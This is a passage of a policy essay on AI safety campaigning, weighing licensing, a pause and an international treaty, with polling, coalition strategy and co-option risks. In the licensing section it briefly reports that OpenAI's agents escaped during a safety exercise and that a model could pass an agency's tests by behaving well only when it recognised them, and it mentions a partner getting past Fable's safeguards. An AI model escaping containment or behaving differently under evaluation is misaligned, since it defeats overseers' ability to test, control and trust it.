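Licensing had powerful supporters much earlier. In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke licences. That September the senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework in which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4.

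Congress did not enact the framework. Two years later the same senators backed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers put advanced systems through federal testing before deployment and fine violators at least $1 million a day. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, shows that the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced, and that only one of the committee's 28 members has cosponsored it.

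Licensing should still be the easiest of the three to legislate. Governments already license drugs and aircraft, a country can start without waiting for others, and companies that meet the standard can keep selling. Those same features make it hard to rally supporters around licensing. They would have to trust an agency they can't observe, and argue about test standards when they had hoped to stop something. Crowds do march for "regulation", but the word is so broad that a government can offer almost any measure in response.

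### Licensing without a law

In 2026 the United States got something close to licensing. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for testing frontier models and stated that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing. But ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

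David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the partner had found a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could find. The models returned on 1 July.

OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials approved. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argued that the government's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same view. By October the administration still had not published its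 framework, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent sources.

This is somewhat encouraging for campaigners who want licensing, because it showed that the US government can take a frontier model off the market in an evening. But they would want to avoid licensing of this kind. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst version of licensing, "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

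An older fear is that licensing entrenches large firms. They can afford lawyers and safety tests that a start-up can't, and they help to write the standards, so critics were suspicious when Altman asked for licensing. Supporters can reply that only companies training frontier models would need a licence, and those are already rich. That answers the worry about start-ups fairly well, but it doesn't address favouritism. Conner imagines a president who blocks one company's model and approves another from a rival in which the president's family has invested. Conner wants Congress to require public disclosure and review by the courts, and Rozenshtein wants it to set standards and a defined process.

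Licensing a model's release also comes too late to prevent some harm. OpenAI's agents escaped during a safety exercise, before the question of selling them arose, according to Axios. A model could also pass the agency's tests by behaving well only when it recognised them, then do harm after release. To prevent such accidents, the agency would have to license training and often refuse. A strict enough agency could come close to imposing a pause. For decades after the United States set up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, companies started and finished hardly any new reactors, though high costs also contributed.

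### Polls

Most polling on a pause is old. In the week after the 2023 letter, YouGov found that between 58 and 61 percent of American adults supported a pause on AI research, depending on how it framed the question. The research group Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and found 51 percent support. That August, 58 percent supported a six-month pause. PauseAI's proposal cites 64 to 69 percent support.

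A six-month pause is much milder than an open-ended halt enforced by treaty, so these numbers are weak evidence of support for PauseAI's present demand. None of these polls asked the same people about a pause, a treaty and licensing, so they can't show which demand would attract the most support. Pollsters could learn more by asking one sample about all three, then asking again on the assumption that China carries on. Support for the nuclear freeze collapsed when pollsters suggested a Soviet advantage, and support for an AI pause may be just as fragile.

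### What the choice depends on

Much of the disagreement is about whether rivals would comply. Da Rui and Fournes point out that China's 2025 safety framework added loss of control to the risks it tracks, and that leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about catastrophe. They also report that Beijing is preparing a $295 billion plan for data centres, and PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia to press the Chinese government. Gould, a volunteer with PauseAI Australia, first put the chance of a pause treaty at about 15 percent, and now puts it higher but well below 50. People who think a treaty is out of reach have good reason to prefer licensing, which a country can adopt alone. But someone who expects uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone will see little value in staying ahead of China, and may think even a 15 percent chance of a treaty is worth campaigning for.

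Campaigners also disagree about partial measures. A licensing agency would train inspectors and track chips, both of which a treaty would need. But licensing could also let politicians tell worried voters that they had dealt with the problem, much as the House did when it passed a weakened freeze resolution and then voted for a new missile. Elmore expected a demand for a pause to make licensing look moderate, and so improve its chances of passing. If so, campaigners who ask for a pause may get licensing instead, while those who ask for licensing have less to fall back on. But if a campaign has told its supporters that nothing short of a pause will work, they may treat a useful law as a defeat.

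The choice of demand also depends on how soon superintelligence might arrive. A treaty needs negotiation, ratification and inspection methods that researchers are still inventing, so it suits people who expect superintelligence to be many years away or who think a crisis would speed governments up. Congress has spent more than three years on licensing without passing it. If superintelligence is only a year or two away, the fastest tool is the one the Commerce Department used in June, and a campaign might do better to demand that the president use it on every company until there is a treaty. That would be a unilateral pause, which PauseAI has ruled out demanding, and the next president could cancel it.

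## The case for several demands

Critics of message discipline disagree about what should replace it, though few want campaigners to say whatever they like. Some think different groups should press different demands, because nobody knows which will succeed. Others want one coalition to publish a list of demands. Others accept a single demand, as long as people can support it because they worry about their jobs or electricity bills, and not only about extinction. PauseAI objects mainly to lists, and its own chapters do much of what the other two proposals recommend.

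### Different demands from different groups

A treaty could fail because China refuses to sign it, and licensing could fail because Congress never votes on it. If every group has campaigned for the demand that fails, the movement has no alternative ready. If groups campaign for different demands, the movement will have drafts and sympathetic legislators for more than one of them. This argument is stronger when government responses are hard to predict, as they are now.

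Da Rui and Fournes accept part of this argument. They draw on the strategist Bill Moyer, who thought lasting movements need four kinds of people: citizens who treat the concern as normal, change agents who organise them, reformers who work inside institutions, and rebels who force the issue onto the agenda from outside. PauseAI sees itself as a change agent and counts policy groups such as ControlAI and MIRI as reformers. These groups could still share one demand, with the reformers drafting laws for the pause that PauseAI's volunteers call for. But PauseAI's German chapter has also asked its government to support red lines, meaning limits that no AI system or developer may cross. Its statement was signed by 152 professors, some of whom would probably have hesitated to sign a call for a pause.

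Staff at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, think a whole coalition could support red lines as a policy. One describes the movement as highly uncoordinated, with everyone pushing their own idea, and believes far more people agree on the risks than on the solutions. CeSIA argues that rival states have an interest in preventing the worst outcomes, as they did when they signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that many institutes and advocacy groups already endorse red lines. Most leading AI companies also made voluntary commitments of this kind at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

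CeSIA concedes that the red lines so far are too vague to implement, which may be why companies and their critics can both support them. Once the red lines specify how capable a model is allowed to become, the coalition could split over the limit, and regulators would still need to decide when a company had crossed it.

Getting groups to agree on anything may be the harder problem. An organiser who has tried to coordinate American AI safety groups found that coordination helped somewhat, but groups with different funders and principles don't drop their own projects just because they learn of another group's. In Britain, Pull The Plug wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. Its supporters and PauseAI's can march together, but an assembly might vote against a pause.

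### Whether radicals help moderates

If groups ask for different things, the boldest demand might make the others look reasonable. Elmore expected a demand for a pause to help licensing in this way. Campaigners often cite climate policy, where Extinction Rebellion demanded that Britain reach net-zero emissions by 2025 and Parliament adopted a target of 2050. But Extinction Rebellion also blocked roads and bridges, so the example can't show whether its demand or its tactics influenced Parliament, if either did.

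Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effects of radical tactics and radical agendas separately in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about the animal rights movement and one about the climate movement. All participants read the same description of a moderate group, but the description of another group in the same movement varied. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property or violence, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

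These experiments weaken the argument that asking for a pause will help licensing, because the effect depended on a group's tactics rather than its demands. PauseAI has a radical demand but mild tactics, and it has ruled out violence for good moral and practical reasons. The experiments don't settle the matter, though. They measured how people felt about a group after reading a short description, while Elmore's claim was about which laws politicians come to see as moderate over years of argument.

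One anecdote supports Elmore's side. Da Rui and Fournes report that after PauseAI's conference at the European Parliament in February 2026, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, suggested extending the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI towards conditional limits on development. PauseAI had asked for a pause and he responded with a milder proposal, but he might have made the same suggestion at a conference on conditional limits.

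### A list of demands

In *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, Clare (2023) drew a lesson from opponents of new housing. England's most effective anti-housebuilding organisation is called the Campaign to Protect Rural England, not Pause Housebuilding. Such groups usually say they welcome new homes as long as the homes are affordable, acceptable to neighbours and harmless to birds, but these conditions prevent any building if no developer can meet them all.

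Clare suggested that AI campaigners ask for independent safety audits, ethics reviews, economic analyses, public reports on risk and compensation for people who lose work to automation. Each demand is hard to argue against and brings its own supporters. Companies would have to prove their models were safe, and a company that couldn't do this for a model larger than any before it should not release it. Clare also thought these demands were closer to what most people in AI safety want, which is safe progress rather than an end to it.

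Some polling supports Clare's view. Rethink Priorities, which found 51 percent support for a pause in 2023, also found that 70 percent of Americans thought the government should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because a fifth of respondents took a neutral position on the pause, while the reported answers on regulation were only yes, no and don't know.

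The housing comparison is imperfect, because builders have less power than AI companies and governments don't fear falling behind China in housing. Campaigners against genetically modified crops and nuclear power openly opposed the technology and still won a lot. Moderate demands can also meet strong resistance. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which applied only to very large or expensive models and required safety plans, yearly outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. Leading AI companies fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Some safety advocates concluded that they had gained nothing by asking for less.

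Opponents of data centres have since tried Clare's approach almost literally. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) describes them as using the familiar methods of local opposition and red tape. Legislators in at least twelve states proposed moratoria on construction, and Maine's passed both chambers before the governor vetoed it. Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium. Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* attacked their bill as a pause on AI by other means and called its advocates Luddites. Local objections therefore got a bill through a state legislature, but campaigners were still called Luddites, a label PauseAI uses message discipline to avoid.

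A campaign with several demands can still threaten politicians. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that Guardrails Action warned politicians before the midterm elections that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations. A candidate can take that threat seriously without knowing which regulation the group wants most. But after the election, the winner picks the easiest one.

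Lists of demands also help bring organisations together. Hardin (2026) announced a set of AI principles on 4 March in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, on behalf of faith groups, conservative media figures, unions and progressive organisations. More than 40 bodies have added their logos to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, ControlAI and PauseAI. The Future of Life Institute grouped the principles under five headings, from keeping humans in charge to holding companies accountable, and included a clause against a race to superintelligence.

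Few of these organisations would have joined a march calling to "Pause AI". But signatories only had to agree with the "spirit" of the principles, so a legislator can't tell which of them would campaign for the clause on superintelligence if it became a bill. Signing put PauseAI alongside some respectable organisations, and it could still demand a pause under its own name.

The March for an AI Treaty on 14 November had one demand in its title and about nine on its list. That may be a workable compromise, because newspapers can report the title and allies can find their own concerns on the list. But a politician could endorse the treaty, ignore the other demands and still claim to have answered the marchers.

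### One demand and many grievances

Most people who dislike AI worry about work, children, privacy or a nearby data centre rather than superintelligence. A campaign that accepts only people who fear extinction will stay small. If it lets people join for their own reasons, it can grow and still give politicians a single thing to do. The nuclear freeze campaign brought admirals and pacifists together in this way.

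PauseAI does some of this itself. Its 2026 campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" starts with employment and moves on to catastrophic risk. In France, the campaign attracted six partner organisations and held demonstrations in three cities. PauseAI also organised its February 2026 march in London with groups concerned about present-day harms. Da Rui and Fournes say that people who had come because of those harms chose a pause of their own accord at an assembly afterwards, though they had just marched with PauseAI. In Pittsburgh, a new AI Safety Coalition has recruited a student Democratic club and two unions with about 1,000 members each, and is pressing for a US-China treaty.

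Irreplaceable, the largest attempt so far, began with three aims. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national unions launched it in August 2026 to win "a say" for ordinary Americans in how companies use AI, "a stake" in the economy it creates, and "a slowdown" to prevent systems that threaten humanity. *Our Plan* calls for a coalition to write a shared federal agenda in 2027. Every politician who wants the movement's support in 2028 would have to endorse all three aims, and binding rules would be in force by January 2030.

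Coxon resigned a few weeks after the launch. By mid-October the organisers were leading with one demand, "Freeze AI Now", and had called a national walkout for 20 October. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the youth group Gen-Z for Change. PauseAI is not among them. The organisers kept the older complaints about stolen work, lost jobs, climate damage and surveillance, but now presented them as reasons for a freeze. They also cited the million people who filled Central Park in 1982. Their original timetable delayed the shared agenda until the following year, and a single demand let them act while people were still paying attention.

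Activists rallied in 50 cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). About two dozen came to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, some with signs that read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen at a protest in the same city a month earlier, so 18 partners and a sharper slogan made no visible difference to the size of the crowd there. One city on a working Tuesday is a poor test of a national campaign, but the crowd was far smaller than the one in Central Park. PauseAI's rally in London a month later drew around 1,000 people, though it was held on a Saturday and in a single place.

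Supporters who join a campaign for different reasons may leave once their own concerns are met. *How AI divided New York’s democratic socialists* (Capelouto, 2026) describes members who agreed that the AI industry was bad but disagreed about why. A volunteer with PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of its recruits care much less about extinction than about other grievances. Its volunteers try to bring every conversation with politicians back to extinction. If a government cut electricity bills and paid to retrain workers, many supporters of a freeze could reasonably stop campaigning, while companies continued training AI models.

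### Co-option

Other actors could also co-opt a movement's energy or wording for their own ends. TsviBT, a commenter on da Rui and Fournes's essay, relayed this worry from people in a group chat. They expected someone to capture any mass movement against AI and leave the world worse off than with no movement at all. For example, politicians might respond to public anger with rules that entrench the leading companies, or that stop American developers and leave China in the lead. One precedent raised in the discussion was the Interstate Commerce Commission. Congress created it in 1887 to regulate the railways, but critics say the railways came to control it. TsviBT thought the risk was real but did not outweigh the benefits of campaigning for a global stop.

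Another commenter answered that any attempt at regulation needs political will from somewhere, and that even captured rules might slow the race compared with open competition. The commenter conceded that good rules are harder to win once captured ones are in place, but saw this as a reason to be careful, not to give up. TsviBT replied that someone in the chat had seemed to prefer quiet diplomacy, which would be harder to hijack than a public movement. But officials who negotiate in private have little protection if an industry lobbies against them, which was PauseAI's reason for building a constituency.

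PauseAI replied that organisers can design a movement to resist co-option. It agreed that the shapeless mass of angry people pictured in the group chat would be easy to steer, and cited Occupy Wall Street as a movement without a clear demand. PauseAI wants "a clear ask that's tamper-evident", meaning one that nobody can water down without supporters noticing. It also relies on nonpartisanship, on training members to expect manipulation, and on a licence that lets the central organisation stop a chapter from using its name. A PauseAI Australia director gave a small example of this in practice. When a volunteer proposed ethical investment guidelines for AI companies, a colleague with experience of climate campaigns warned within minutes that the industry could use them for greenwashing.

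### When companies ask for a slowdown

A statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon tested the reply. On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, he wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve AI models. This would not meet PauseAI's demand that companies stop training more capable models, because slower improvement still produces them. Anyone who knows that demand can see the difference.

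But campaigners have helped to blur it. Irreplaceable printed Amodei's sentence above its petition for a freeze, beside warnings from Coxon and Hubinger. Quoting him makes sense, since an admission from the head of an AI company persuades people who would ignore a protester. But it may also lead them to think he supports a freeze. If Anthropic then announced a slower release schedule, some would believe they had won.

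OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

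This resembles a pause in one important way, because developers would have to show that it was safe to continue, but it falls short of PauseAI's demand. Companies could keep building stronger models until they reached the first limit, whereas PauseAI wants them to stop now. The agreement would also be between companies, and PauseAI wants a binding treaty between governments. The proposal is much closer to a conditional pause, and it would be hard to distinguish from some versions of a ban on superintelligence. Campaigners who ask only for such a ban would therefore find it harder than PauseAI to explain why an offer like this isn't enough.

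So people who have read PauseAI's demand can tell if it is replaced with a weaker one, but most supporters will have seen only the word "pause" on a placard. Even those who notice may be unable to stop the change, as supporters of the nuclear freeze found when the House weakened their resolution.

The companies may also have financial reasons to want a slowdown. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggested that the real reason for one could be the rate at which Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money, rather than safety. Even if that's true, a slowdown that helps the companies financially could still make everyone safer, but it becomes co-option if governments accept it in place of something stronger.

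A precise demand can also fail even if nobody alters it. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected that companies could easily game this measure and that it misses much of what makes models capable. He also wrote that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A law with that limit would not have covered any of those models. PauseAI's 2024 proposal has a lower limit and also covers any model that its developers expect to outperform GPT-4. This closes the gap, but someone would have to judge what the developers expected.
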